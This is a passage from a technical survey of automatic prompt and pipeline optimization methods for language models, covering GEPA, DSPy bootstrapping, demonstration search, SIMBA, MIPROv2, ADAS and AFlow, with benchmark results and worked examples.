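In step 6, GEPA instructs the proposer to include specialised facts about the task and any strategy that generalizes in the prompt. For the module that writes the second search query, the seed prompt was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The optimized prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini tells the module to "avoid merely paraphrasing the original question", which could help with almost any question. It also includes an example query about the population of Madeira, which would directly help with only a few questions.

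The acceptance test in step 7 takes little compute but is unreliable. Suppose answers are either right or wrong, the parent solves 70% of tasks, and the two sets of results are independent. A rewrite that also solves 70% would pass 33% of the time by luck, and one that solves 80% would pass only 42% of the time. In practice, the parent and the rewrite run on the same three tasks, so they tie more often and fewer rewrites pass. *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (Zhang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that 17% of GEPA's steps on a set of math problems led to a full evaluation. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) notes that a rewrite can pass the test and still do no better than its parent on the whole selection set.

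Fully evaluating accepted rewrites uses most of the rollout budget. With 300 selection tasks, a rejected rewrite uses six rollouts and an accepted one uses 306. One of Agrawal and colleagues' runs used 6,871 rollouts, enough for at most 21 accepted rewrites. *RoboPhD* (2026) tested GEPA with only 1,500 rollouts. GEPA explored about seven candidates with 200 selection tasks and about 13 with 100. It scored higher on all four benchmarks with 100 tasks, including by 2.1 points on questions about financial documents.

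Rewriting does not always improve a prompt. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to look for a prompt that would make Qwen3 8B endorse people's actions in the same cases as human respondents did. After about 8,000 rollouts, GEPA had found no better instruction and returned the original prompt.

### Choosing which candidate to rewrite

A greedy search always rewrites the candidate with the highest average. GEPA instead looks for candidates that do best on particular tasks, since these may contain useful ideas that the overall leader lacks. Here is an invented example with three selection tasks:

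| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 |

GEPA first finds the best score on each task. Candidate A leads on task 1, B and C tie on task 2, and B leads on task 3. GEPA then removes any candidate dominated by another, meaning the other does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. B dominates C, so C is removed. The remaining candidates form the Pareto frontier.

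GEPA picks a candidate from the frontier with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which it has the best score. A leads on one task and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. A greedy search would always pick B and never build on what A does well on task 1. C has a higher average than A, but GEPA removes it because B scores at least as well on every task.

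This rule favours strong candidates much less when answers are either right or wrong. All the candidates that solve a task tie for the lead on it, and all candidates tie for the lead, at zero, on a task that none of them solves. Suppose no candidate solves 60 of the 300 tasks. A candidate that solves 200 tasks then counts as leading on 260, and one that solves 170 counts as leading on 230. If these two form the frontier, their chances of being selected are 53% and 47%.

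Agrawal and colleagues compared three selection rules with Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks, leaving the rest of GEPA unchanged. Pareto selection raised the average score by 12.44 points over the seed prompts. Greedy selection raised it by 6.05 points, and beam search, which kept the best four candidates as ProTeGi does, raised it by 5.11. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, greedy selection gained 16 points, compared with 20 for Pareto selection. Greedy selection did worst on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, where the score fell from 36.90 to 30.44.

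These figures give one score for each rule on each benchmark, and the outcome of a search can vary from run to run. They are good evidence that the selection rule matters, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

### Results on six benchmarks

The main experiments also used HoVer, where a pipeline must find the documents needed to check a claim, and PUPA, where it must get help from an outside model without revealing the user's private details. The other two benchmarks, AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math, are sets of math problems. For Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, which they ran for 24,000 rollouts per benchmark.

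| Benchmark | Qwen3 8B: seed | Qwen3 8B: GRPO | Qwen3 8B: GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini: seed | GPT-4.1 Mini: TextGrad | GPT-4.1 Mini: GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 38.00 | 62.33 | 69.00 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 47.79 | 48.64 | 52.72 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 46.33 | 47.67 | 51.67 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 78.57 | 85.68 | 94.47 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 49.33 | 46.67 | 59.33 |
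| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 58.20 | 63.84 | 64.13 |
| **Average** | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 53.03 | 59.14 | 65.22 |

GEPA had the highest score in every row except AIME-2025 with Qwen3 8B, where reinforcement learning led by six points. That lead is weak evidence because the benchmark has only 30 problems, which the model attempted five times each. On GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA also beat MIPROv2, which searches over instructions and demonstrations together and averaged 58.67 with a similar number of rollouts. TextGrad also used a similar number of rollouts but could not use GEPA's separate feedback for each module.

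With Qwen3 8B, more than 80% of GEPA's total gain came from HotpotQA, HoVer and PUPA. The feedback on these benchmarks is very specific. For HotpotQA and HoVer, it lists the documents the pipeline still has to find, and for PUPA, it splits the score into answer quality and leaked details. The feedback on IFBench also names the instructions the model broke, but the gain was under two points. This is probably because the IFBench test set contains kinds of instruction that do not appear in the training tasks, so lessons about particular instructions carry over less well. Comparing GEPA with the generate-and-select control from Chen can help show how much analysing failures adds.

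GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per benchmark on Qwen3 8B, about 3 to 13 times fewer than reinforcement learning. Agrawal and colleagues also report up to 35 times fewer, counting only the rollouts until GEPA found its best prompt. The comparison shows that GEPA learns faster with few rollouts, but not which method would score higher with unlimited rollouts.

An outside study, *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), also found a gain from GEPA, which raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on the math benchmark MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt included an instruction to output only the final answer in a box, with no explanation after the reasoning. The gain may therefore come largely from answers being easier for the grading program to parse.

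### When merging candidates hurts

GEPA can also combine two candidates that share an ancestor but have improvements in different modules. If one has a better prompt for writing search queries and the other has a better prompt for answering, the merged pipeline uses both.

With GPT-4.1 Mini, merging raised the average from 65.22 to 66.36, although HotpotQA fell from 69.00 to 65.67. With Qwen3 8B, merging lowered the average from 54.85 to 52.40, and IFBench fell from 38.61 to 28.23, more than eight points below the seed prompt's score. Agrawal and colleagues blame the timing of the merges and the share of the budget spent on them, since they had used the same settings for both models.

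Modules can also depend on each other, so an answering prompt developed alongside one query writer may work less well with another. GEPA still tests the merged pipeline, but its selection tasks do not include the new kinds of instruction in IFBench's test set. According to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, merging is on by default, with at most five merges per run. An evaluator can run the search with and without merging and compare validation results.

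### Giving the proposer better evidence

A proposer that sees only failures may fix them with changes that break cases the prompt already handled. *No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that methods based on failures made most of their progress in the first two or three steps. After that, the prompts filled up with details about particular examples. The paper's optimizer, GRACE, shows the proposer three successes and three failures and asks it to keep what already works. It rejects any rewrite that does not improve the validation score. After five rejections in a row, it has the proposer shorten the prompt and replace specific details with general advice.

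On five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, with DeepSeek-V3 as the target model, GRACE averaged 94.1% and ProTeGi 88.1%. GRACE generated at most 80 prompts and ProTeGi about 300. Shi and colleagues reported the best test result among each method's top prompts, so both averages are probably a little high.

*Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) also uses successes, but picks them from the same kind of task as the failures. For the train problems, the proposer might see some journeys past midnight that the model got right and some that it got wrong. The differences between the two groups suggest what to change.

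GEPA shuffles the feedback tasks and takes the next three, regardless of the candidate's weaknesses. AdaGEPA, a variant by Chen and colleagues, can replace one of the three with a task that targets a known weakness. With the same budget, its average validation scores were higher than GEPA's on six benchmarks. Replacing all three sometimes sped up early progress but did not reliably produce a better final prompt.

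*Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) collects failures from several runs, sorts them by where the reasoning first goes wrong, and writes guidance for those categories. *ESPO* (2026) groups errors into three to seven patterns. Its proposer uses about 39% as many tokens as GEPA's, but a full run costs about the same because ESPO spends more on comparing candidates.

More rewrites per step can also help. Zhang and colleagues let GEPA draw several candidates from the frontier and write several new versions of each before updating the pool. With the same number of rollouts, the best setting raised GPT-4.1 Mini's test score from 49.0% to 60.0% on HoVer and from 68.9% to 72.1% on LiveBench-Math. The second gain is only about five of 168 problems, and both gains come from the best of several settings. Four rewrites per step also cut the running time on LiveBench-Math from 7.7 hours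 to 4.1.

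## Choosing worked examples for the prompt

The optimizers described so far mainly rewrite the instruction. Others leave the instruction alone and search for the demonstrations that raise the score most.

### What a demonstration shows the model

A demonstration can settle details that the instruction leaves open. In the train problems, an example ending in "30" shows the model that it should answer with only the number of minutes. In a sentiment task, examples labelled "positive", "negative" and "neutral" show that "mixed" is not an allowed label. If an example includes reasoning, the model can also copy the method.

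Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, give two examples of such copying. One task describes a chain of people who accuse each other of lying and asks whether the last person tells the truth. Demonstrations that worked through the chain one person at a time raised accuracy from 55% to 97%. The other task is to pick the sarcastic sentence out of two. The best demonstrations for it gave only the answer and raised accuracy from 73% to 87%. The prompt still told the model to proceed in stages, but the model followed the examples instead.

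### Bootstrapping demonstrations from the model's own successes

Most datasets contain questions and answers but no worked reasoning. Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, get the reasoning from a model by a procedure they call bootstrapping:

1. A teacher program attempts the training tasks, once or several times each. By default, the teacher is the pipeline itself, without demonstrations.
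2. The metric scores each final output.
3. The optimizer discards the runs that fail. For each run that passes, it keeps the trace, which records what went into and came out of every module.
4. It inserts some of these traces into the prompts as demonstrations, giving each module its own part of the trace.

With the seed prompt, the model solved 23 of the 40 training problems about trains, so one pass would give 23 traces. Only the final answers need labels. In a pipeline that searches for documents, for example, a query that leads to a correct final answer becomes a demonstration for the module that writes queries, so nobody has to write an ideal query.

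Khattab and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with GPT-3.5. A program that prompted the model to reason before answering got 72.9% of the test questions right with bootstrapped demonstrations and 72.4% with reasoning written by people. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the model's own examples were about as good as the human-written ones.

Another program prompted the model for only the answer. It scored 24.0% on the development questions with no demonstrations and 33.1% with eight random question-answer pairs. Bootstrapping raised the score to 44.0%, although the same questions were also used in selecting the demonstrations. In the bootstrapped examples, the model had written its reasoning in the answer field. The metric accepted this because it checked only the final number. The demonstrations therefore turned the program into a chain-of-thought prompt with the same instruction.

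### Random search over sets of demonstrations

Some sets of traces work much better than others, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones will. Random search draws $N$ sets of $K$ demonstrations each, scores every set on the validation tasks and keeps the best:

$$E^{*} = \arg\max_{E \in \{E_1,\dots,E_N\}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mu(\Phi(x_i;\,I,E,\theta),\,m_i)$$

Here $I$ is the fixed instruction and $E$ a set of demonstrations. The search takes $N \times n$ rollouts and needs no proposer model.

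The 23 train traces allow 1,771 sets of three. Testing 32 of them on 100 validation problems takes 3,200 rollouts. The 32 sets are under 2% of the total, but the chance that at least one of them is among the best 5% is about $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or 81%. The search may still pick a set outside the best 5%, since the validation scores are noisy.

Other searches base each new attempt on earlier scores. Wan and colleagues tested a mutation search, which repeatedly swaps one demonstration in the best set found so far. Optuna, a general-purpose optimization tool, can model which choices tend to go with high scores.

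*A Comparative Study of DSPy Teleprompter Algorithms* (Sarmah, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024) compared such methods for prompting GPT-4o to detect unsupported answers. Plain bootstrapping reached 81.6% accuracy, slightly less than the 82.1% of a chain-of-thought prompt without demonstrations. Random search reached 84.0% and Optuna 85.6%, each with only three candidate sets. With 375 test examples, the standard error is nearly two points, and random search had a higher F1 than Optuna. The results favour comparing several sets over taking the first one, but they don't show which search is better.

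### Wan and colleagues' comparison of examples and instructions

Wan and colleagues tested whether a fixed budget is better used on instructions or demonstrations. They used more than 20 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, with 20% of each task's data for validation and 80% for testing. Four optimizers tried to improve the seed instruction, "Let's think step by step": APE, OPRO, ProTeGi and PromptAgent, which plans its edits with a tree search. Each could evaluate up to 32 prompts on the validation set.

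The demonstrations were the target model's own correct answers on validation tasks, three to a prompt. Random search and mutation search could each evaluate 32 sets. The table gives average test accuracy for PaLM 2:

| Instruction | No demonstrations (%) | Three random ones (%) | Random search (%) | Mutation search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60.3 | 66.9 | 71.2 | 72.9 |
| OPRO | 63.0 | 68.5 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
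| APE | 65.0 | 69.1 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| PromptAgent | 65.7 | 67.7 | 72.5 | 72.8 |
| ProTeGi | 68.1 | 70.8 | 75.9 | 77.3 |

Random search with the seed instruction scored 71.2%. The best optimized instruction, ProTeGi's, scored 68.1% alone and 70.8% with random demonstrations. With the seed instruction, choosing demonstrations by similarity to the question or for variety worked no better than choosing them at random.

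The highest scores in the table come from optimizing both parts, which takes twice the budget. Wan and colleagues therefore also divided a single budget of 32 evaluations between the two. Every split they tried beat using all 32 on one part, and the best split scored nearly as high as the doubled budget.

The advantage of demonstrations was smaller with a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The seed instruction alone scored 75.1%, ProTeGi's instruction 80.4%, and the seed instruction with demonstrations chosen by random search 83.3%. Optimized demonstrations also had a smaller generalization gap than optimized instructions in every comparison.

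Some optimized instructions contained examples. ProTeGi's proposer sometimes copied failed tasks into the new instruction. On a task about the order of adjectives, ProTeGi's best prompt scored 84.5%. It scored 80.5% with only the copied examples and 71.0% with only the remaining text, so the instruction optimizer succeeded on this task largely by adding demonstrations.

The comparison favours demonstrations in one respect, because the seed instruction does not describe the task and so even a random example adds a lot of information. Wan and colleagues tested only tasks with short answers that a program can check, not open-ended writing.

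### Stronger instructions since 2024

Agrawal and colleagues reported the opposite result in 2025. GEPA, which changes only instructions, beat MIPROv2, which also chooses demonstrations, on both models they tested. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA averaged 54.85 and MIPROv2 averaged 47.84. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the result to newer models' better grasp of instructions and to GEPA's design. GEPA's prompts often contain detailed rules for the task instead of copied examples, unlike the prompts Wan and colleagues examined.

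This comparison changes the search method as well as the part of the prompt being optimized. A cleaner test is to run MIPROv2 with and without demonstrations, which Agrawal and colleagues did on GPT-4.1 Mini:

| Benchmark | Instructions only | Instructions and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.00 | 58.00 |
| IFBench | 52.04 | 49.15 |
| HoVer | 51.33 | 48.33 |
| PUPA | 91.85 | 83.37 |
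| AIME-2025 | 48.67 | 51.33 |
| LiveBench-Math | 60.97 | 61.84 |
| **Average** | 57.14 | 58.67 |

The higher average with demonstrations comes entirely from HotpotQA. On the other five benchmarks, demonstrations lowered the score by about two points on average. Whether they help seems to depend on the task, even with the same model and optimizer.

In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) found mixed results with newer models. They repeatedly optimized the prompt of a judge, a model that rates chatbot conversations from 1 to 5, and measured how far its ratings were from human ones. In one set of runs with GPT-5.4 nano as the judge, searching for examples reduced the error by 8% and GEPA reduced it by 26%. With Gemma 4, a larger example search reduced the error by 39%, close to the best result of 44%. The size of the search may explain part of the difference between the two judges.

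Chosen examples also kept reducing error when the mix of ratings changed abruptly. On Gemma 4, the error with chosen examples stayed about 40% below the original prompt's. The error of one method that rewrote the scoring rules went from 59% below the original prompt's to 11% above it. These figures are medians of three runs.

### SIMBA: examples and self-written rules

SIMBA, short for Stochastic Introspective Mini-Batch Ascent, can add either a demonstration or a written rule at each change. The chess study *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) groups it with MIPROv2 as an optimizer of both parts of the prompt. The source code published by DSPy gives the following procedure and default settings:

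1. **Sample runs.** SIMBA takes 32 training tasks and runs each one six times, using programs from its pool.
2. **Find uneven tasks.** It ranks the tasks by the difference between their best and worst scores. A task that the model solves in some runs and fails in others comes first.
3. **Make candidates.** For each of the top tasks, SIMBA copies a program from the pool and may drop some of its demonstrations. It then chooses at random between two changes. One adds a successful run as a demonstration. For the other, a language model compares a good run with a bad one and writes a rule.
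4. **Test them.** Up to seven new candidates run on the same 32 tasks. All of them join the pool, and SIMBA records the best.
5. **Repeat and choose.** After eight rounds, SIMBA runs up to seven programs, the original and a spread of the recorded winners, on the whole training set and returns the best.

Suppose the model solves a train problem in four of six runs and fails the other two because it doesn't convert hours to minutes. SIMBA might add one of the four successful runs to the prompt, or a rule such as "Convert hours to minutes before answering." A task the model always fails has no successful run to learn from, so SIMBA ranks it low.

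When SIMBA draws a program from its candidates, program $i$, with average score $s_i$, has probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i/0.2}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/0.2}}$$

For programs scoring 0.61, 0.70 and 0.74, the selection probabilities are 22%, 35% and 43%. This favours the highest-scoring program more than EvoPrompt's rule does, but weaker programs can still be selected.

With 100 training tasks, a default SIMBA run takes about 4,000 rollouts. SIMBA chooses its final prompt by scoring candidates on the training set, which also supplied the demonstrations. If a prompt contains four solved tasks, those four count towards its score and can inflate it by up to four points out of 100.

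DSPy's *Tutorial* on advanced tool use avoids this by testing the winner on separate tasks. A GPT-4o agent had to answer questions with unfamiliar tools in at most five steps. Training with SIMBA on 100 tasks raised the agent's accuracy on 300 others from 35.0% to 60.7%. This is a single run, but the gain is far too large to be sampling error. The metric required an exact match, so some of the gain may come from better formatting.

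*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, on writing configuration files for cloud services. The pipeline optimized with SIMBA passed 45.2% of 186 tasks, and the one optimized with GEPA passed 53.2%. The GEPA pipeline could also look up documentation and had passed 45.7% before optimization, so the eight-point difference can't be attributed to the optimizers alone. Half of the SIMBA pipeline's failures involved settings the model had invented. A worked example shows the correct settings for one service but gives little help with another.

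### When demonstrations fail

Bootstrapping needs some successes to start from. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each task, one pass over 40 tasks has a 67% chance of producing no successful traces. Ten attempts per task reduce that chance to about 2%.

*ESPO* includes an extreme case in which the seed prompt for PUPA told the model to refuse to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.6% with this prompt and 1.5% after bootstrapping, presumably because the model produced hardly any good answers to use as examples. GEPA, which can rewrite the instruction, reached 58.8%.

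One remedy is to bootstrap twice, using the improved program from the first round as the teacher in the second. Khattab and colleagues did this with a Llama 2 13B agent on HotpotQA and raised its score on the development set from 24.7% to 40.0%. A stronger model can also act as the teacher, but its demonstrations may contain knowledge that the target model lacks, which makes it harder to judge the target's own ability.

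Even when there are enough traces, they come disproportionately from tasks the model already does well on. Sarmah and colleagues suspect this hurt their results on some data sources and propose drawing examples from every source in proportion.

A trace can also reach the right answer by a wrong method. For a train that leaves at 9:50 and arrives at 10:20, a model might subtract 50 from 20, drop the minus sign and answer 30. The answer is correct, so the trace passes the metric and becomes a demonstration. Copying the method for a journey from 9:40 to 10:30 gives 10 minutes instead of 50. The risk is greater with yes-or-no questions, where half of blind guesses pass. Validation helps by rejecting sets of demonstrations that lead to wrong answers on other questions. A stricter metric can catch some bad traces earlier, and Khattab and colleagues give one that also requires the answer to appear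 in a retrieved document.

Demonstrations make prompts longer, especially when each contains a full line of reasoning. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's. More examples do not necessarily help. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 80.4% when Wan and colleagues gave it every correct validation trace, and 83.3% when they gave it three chosen by random search.

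Models trained to reason at length can do worse with examples than without them. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that examples with long reasoning lowered the accuracy of five such models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-distilled families. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, declined further as the number of examples grew. The distilled models had learned from the same kind of reasoning during training, so an unfamiliar style does not explain the decline.

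*ReJump* (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 up to three solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 as worked examples. The examples had a larger effect on how the models checked their work and backtracked than on how they broke problems down, and did not consistently improve accuracy.

Using fewer examples may not solve the problem. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) found that the first example alone caused 86–100% of the total loss in accuracy in three small models that process images and text. An evaluator searching for the best examples should therefore also test a prompt without any.

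## Optimizing pipelines of several model calls

A pipeline with several modules has several prompts to optimize, but the metric usually scores only the final answer. When that answer is wrong, the score does not show which module caused the error.

Suppose a pipeline for the train problems has two modules. The first finds the departure and arrival times in a timetable, and the second subtracts one from the other. If the pipeline outputs 40 instead of 30, the first module may have read the wrong line of the timetable, or the second may have subtracted incorrectly. An optimizer that rewrites the wrong prompt wastes rollouts and may break a module that worked.

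### Finding the module that failed

Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, call this the credit assignment problem. It is hard partly because a weak module can hide an improvement in another. Suppose the first module is right on 50% of tasks and the second on 10%, independently of each other, so the pipeline gets about 5% right. Perfecting the first module would raise this only to 10%, a change that an optimizer testing on 100 tasks could easily miss.

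Opsahl-Ong and colleagues considered three ways to assign credit:

- **Change one module at a time.** Any change in the score then comes from that module or from chance. The method is slow, though, and it can reject a good change whose benefit appears only after another module improves. In early tests it worked no better than the alternatives.
- **Let the proposer work it out.** The proposer sees earlier prompts with their scores, as in OPRO. In the version they tested most, each module has its own history, but the scores in it are those of the whole pipeline. A good query prompt therefore gets a low score if it ran alongside a bad answer prompt.
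- **Fit a statistical model.** The model predicts the pipeline's score from the choices made for all the modules, and the optimizer uses its predictions to decide what to try next.

Optimizers that use written criticism can also trace an error backwards through the modules, as TextGrad does. *TextResNet* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) describes three ways this can fail in a pipeline where one module retrieves documents and the next answers from them. The criticism may become so general as it passes back that the retriever's prompt never gets a useful correction. The optimizer may blame the answering module for missing documents and give it a new prompt that encourages it to invent the missing facts. Or the answering module may reason badly from good documents, and the optimizer then changes a retriever that was working.

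TextResNet has a language model sort each criticism into a part for the current module and a part for earlier ones. If the documents were right and the answer was wrong, the earlier module receives an explicit signal to stay as it is. Huang and colleagues support this design with a simplified calculation. Suppose each module adds misleading feedback with variance $\sigma^2$, and each step back removes a piece of it with probability $p$. The total then stays below

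$$\sigma^2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-p)^k = \frac{1-p}{p}\,\sigma^2$$

however many modules there are. Without sorting, it grows in proportion to the length of the pipeline. With $p = 0.5$ the limit is $\sigma^2$, the amount that a single module adds. The calculation assumes that each step has a fresh chance of catching an error. A language model that misreads the same failure in the same way at every step would not meet that assumption.

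### How DSPy represents a pipeline

An optimizer can only improve a pipeline if it can find the prompts inside it. Developers used to write those prompts as long strings in the middle of their code. In DSPy, which Khattab and colleagues introduced in 2023, the developer describes what each model call should do and leaves most of the wording to an optimizer. The framework has three main parts:

- A **signature** names the inputs and outputs of a model call, such as `question -> answer`. DSPy turns the field names into a prompt, and the developer can add an instruction.
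- A **module** applies a prompting technique to a signature. `Predict` asks for the output directly, `ChainOfThought` adds a field for reasoning before the output, and `ReAct` lets the model use tools over several steps. Each module stores its own instruction and demonstrations, which an optimizer can replace.
- An **optimizer** takes the program, some training tasks and a metric, and returns a version of the program that scores higher. Khattab and colleagues call this step compiling, by analogy with turning source code into something a machine can run.

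The following program, simplified from one of theirs, answers questions that need facts from several documents:

```
write_query  = ChainOfThought("context, question -> search_query")
write_answer = ChainOfThought("context, question -> answer")

function run(question):
    context = empty list
    repeat twice:
        query = write_query(context, question)
        add the top 3 passages for query to context
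    return write_answer(context, question)
```

To answer "Which river flows through the town where this novelist was born?", the program might first search for the novelist's birthplace and then for the river there. The program has two modules but makes three model calls, because `write_query` runs twice. To compile it, the developer supplies questions, correct answers and a metric such as exact match, and bootstrapping generates the example search queries.

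Khattab and colleagues tested this program on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, with two models that are now long out of date:

| Program | Demonstrations | GPT-3.5 (%) | Llama 2 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, no search | Random | 31.5 | 21.8 |
| One search, then an answer | Random | 29.8 | 28.0 |
| Two searches, then an answer | Random | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| Two searches, then an answer | Bootstrapped | 39.6 | 36.4 |
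| Several compiled copies combined | Bootstrapped | 45.6 | 41.0 |

Adding searches helped GPT-3.5 only once the modules had good demonstrations, but it helped Llama 2 13B straight away, perhaps because the smaller model knew fewer of the answers. In the last row, the program itself is changed to run several copies and merge their answers, which takes several times as many model calls. The GPT-3.5 figure in that row comes from only half of the test questions.

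### MIPROv2

The first DSPy optimizers chose demonstrations but could not write instructions for several modules. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues added this with MIPRO, short for Multi-prompt Instruction Proposal Optimizer. DSPy's later version, MIPROv2, keeps the same basic method:

1. **Collect demonstrations.** The optimizer bootstraps several sets of demonstrations for each module.
2. **Propose instructions.** A proposer model writes several instructions for each module. It receives a summary of the dataset, a summary of the program's code and some of the collected demonstrations. From the code summary it can learn, for instance, that one module's output goes to a search engine and not to the user.
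3. **Search the combinations.** Each combination has one instruction and one set of demonstrations for every module. Bayesian search picks a combination, runs it on a small batch of tasks and uses the score to choose the next. At intervals, the combination with the best average so far runs on the full set of tasks. MIPRO returns the one with the highest full score.

With $m$ modules, $I$ instructions and $D$ sets of demonstrations per module, the number of combinations is

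$$(I \times D)^m$$

If each of two modules has 10 candidate instructions and 10 candidate sets of demonstrations, there are $(10 \times 10)^2 = 10{,}000$ possible combinations. Testing all of them on 500 tasks would take five million rollouts. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues allowed each optimizer the equivalent of 20 to 50 full evaluations, which is 10,000 to 25,000 rollouts with 500 tasks. Forty full evaluations would cover 0.4% of the combinations. Testing each combination on a small batch of tasks allows more trials for the same number of rollouts, but makes each score noisier.

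Such a small sample can still be useful because every trial provides evidence about four choices at once. In 40 random trials, each of the 10 query instructions appears about four times, each time with different options for the other three choices. If an instruction does well in most of its trials, it is probably a good one.

MIPRO does this with a tree-structured Parzen estimator, a method that divides past trials into a better and a worse group. It favours a choice $v$ with a high ratio

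$$\frac{\ell(v)}{g(v)}$$

where $\ell(v)$ is how often $v$ appears in the better group and $g(v)$ how often it appears in the worse one. Suppose the third query instruction appears in four of the best 10 trials and in one of the other 30. Its ratio is $0.4 / 0.033$, or about 12, so the search will try it more often. (In practice, the method smooths these frequencies so that a choice nobody has tried is not ruled out.) MIPRO uses a version that also tracks which choices do well together, since an answering prompt may suit one query prompt better than another.

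There is little evidence that Bayesian search assigns credit well between modules. When Opsahl-Ong and colleagues optimized only demonstrations, it scored 77.4 on a logic task and random search scored 75.4, but that pipeline has a single module, so the gain can't have come from dividing credit between modules. On the two multi-module tasks, HotpotQA and HoVer, Bayesian search led by only 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The full MIPRO beat the other optimizers on five of seven tasks, but most of that success may come from having good instructions and demonstrations to combine.

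MIPRO's search also never improves the candidates. If all 10 query instructions have the same fault, every combination will have it. GEPA avoids this by writing new prompts throughout the search, though it updates the modules in turn without first identifying which one caused a failure.

### Searching over the program itself

MIPROv2 keeps the pipeline steps the developer wrote, but changing the steps can help about as much as changing the prompts. In *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025) used GPT-4o mini to detect jailbreak attempts. A single-call program with optimized demonstrations reached 93.2% accuracy, while an unoptimized program that took a majority vote over several answers reached 90.0%. The test had only 50 prompts, some of which were blocked by a content filter, so this difference is too small to show which program is better.

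Other optimizers therefore search over the scaffold, which is the code, tools and control flow around the model. Many recent papers call it the harness. The model's weights stay fixed, and *AutoDesign* (2026) describes the optimization as acting on the system surrounding the model.

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had GPT-4 write complete agents as Python functions. GPT-4 could change the prompts, the number and order of model calls, the tool use and the way the agent combined its answers. In each round it read an archive of earlier agents, described a new design, wrote the code and revised it twice to make it more original. The new agent was then run on validation tasks and added to the archive with its score. GPT-4's only feedback was these scores and any error messages, so it had to guess why a design did badly. Hu and colleagues suggested analyzing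 run logs in future work.

With the best agent found after 30 rounds, GPT-3.5 solved 53.4% of a set of multilingual math problems, compared with 39.0% with the best of seven hand-designed agents and 30.6% with a prompt from OPRO. On graduate-level science questions, the gain over OPRO was only 1.7 points, with a margin of error of about three points. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer those questions and that no agent design could supply it. The comparison with OPRO doesn't separate the effect of better design from that of more computation, because many of the discovered agents draft several answers, refine them and combine the best.

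Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, made the search more systematic. AFlow can change the prompts and the code that connects the model calls, but not the model, its temperature or the output format. It also has ready-made building blocks, such as reviewing and revising an answer, voting over several answers, and running tests on generated code. It stores complete pipelines in a tree and repeats four steps:

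1. It picks an existing pipeline, usually one with a high score. A fifth of the probability is spread evenly, so weaker ones keep a chance.
2. A language model reads which earlier changes to this pipeline helped or hurt, along with examples of its wrong answers, and makes one change.
3. The new pipeline runs five times on the validation tasks.
4. AFlow records whether the change beat the parent's score.

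Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell what caused a gain or loss in accuracy. In a run on GSM8K, AFlow added a step that revised answers without further reasoning. Accuracy fell, and since nothing else had changed, the search could record that step as a failure.

With GPT-4o mini, AFlow's pipelines averaged 80.3 on six benchmarks. A direct call to the model averaged 72.8, and the best hand-designed method, which takes the most common of five answers, averaged 76.0. ADAS averaged 67.2, lower than the direct call. The AFlow team ran ADAS themselves and may not have found its best settings, but the result is consistent with ADAS learning little from each failure. AFlow's gains were largest on harder tasks and small on GSM8K, where it reached 93.5% compared with 92.7% for the direct call. The search can be fairly cheap. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction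 Mechanism* (2025) reports that one run cost about 44 US dollars.

### Coding agents as proposers

In 2026, several optimizers replaced the single call to a proposer with a coding agent, a language model that can open files, run commands and edit code. The agent can search long logs for the cause of a failure, whereas earlier proposers saw a few examples or a summary.

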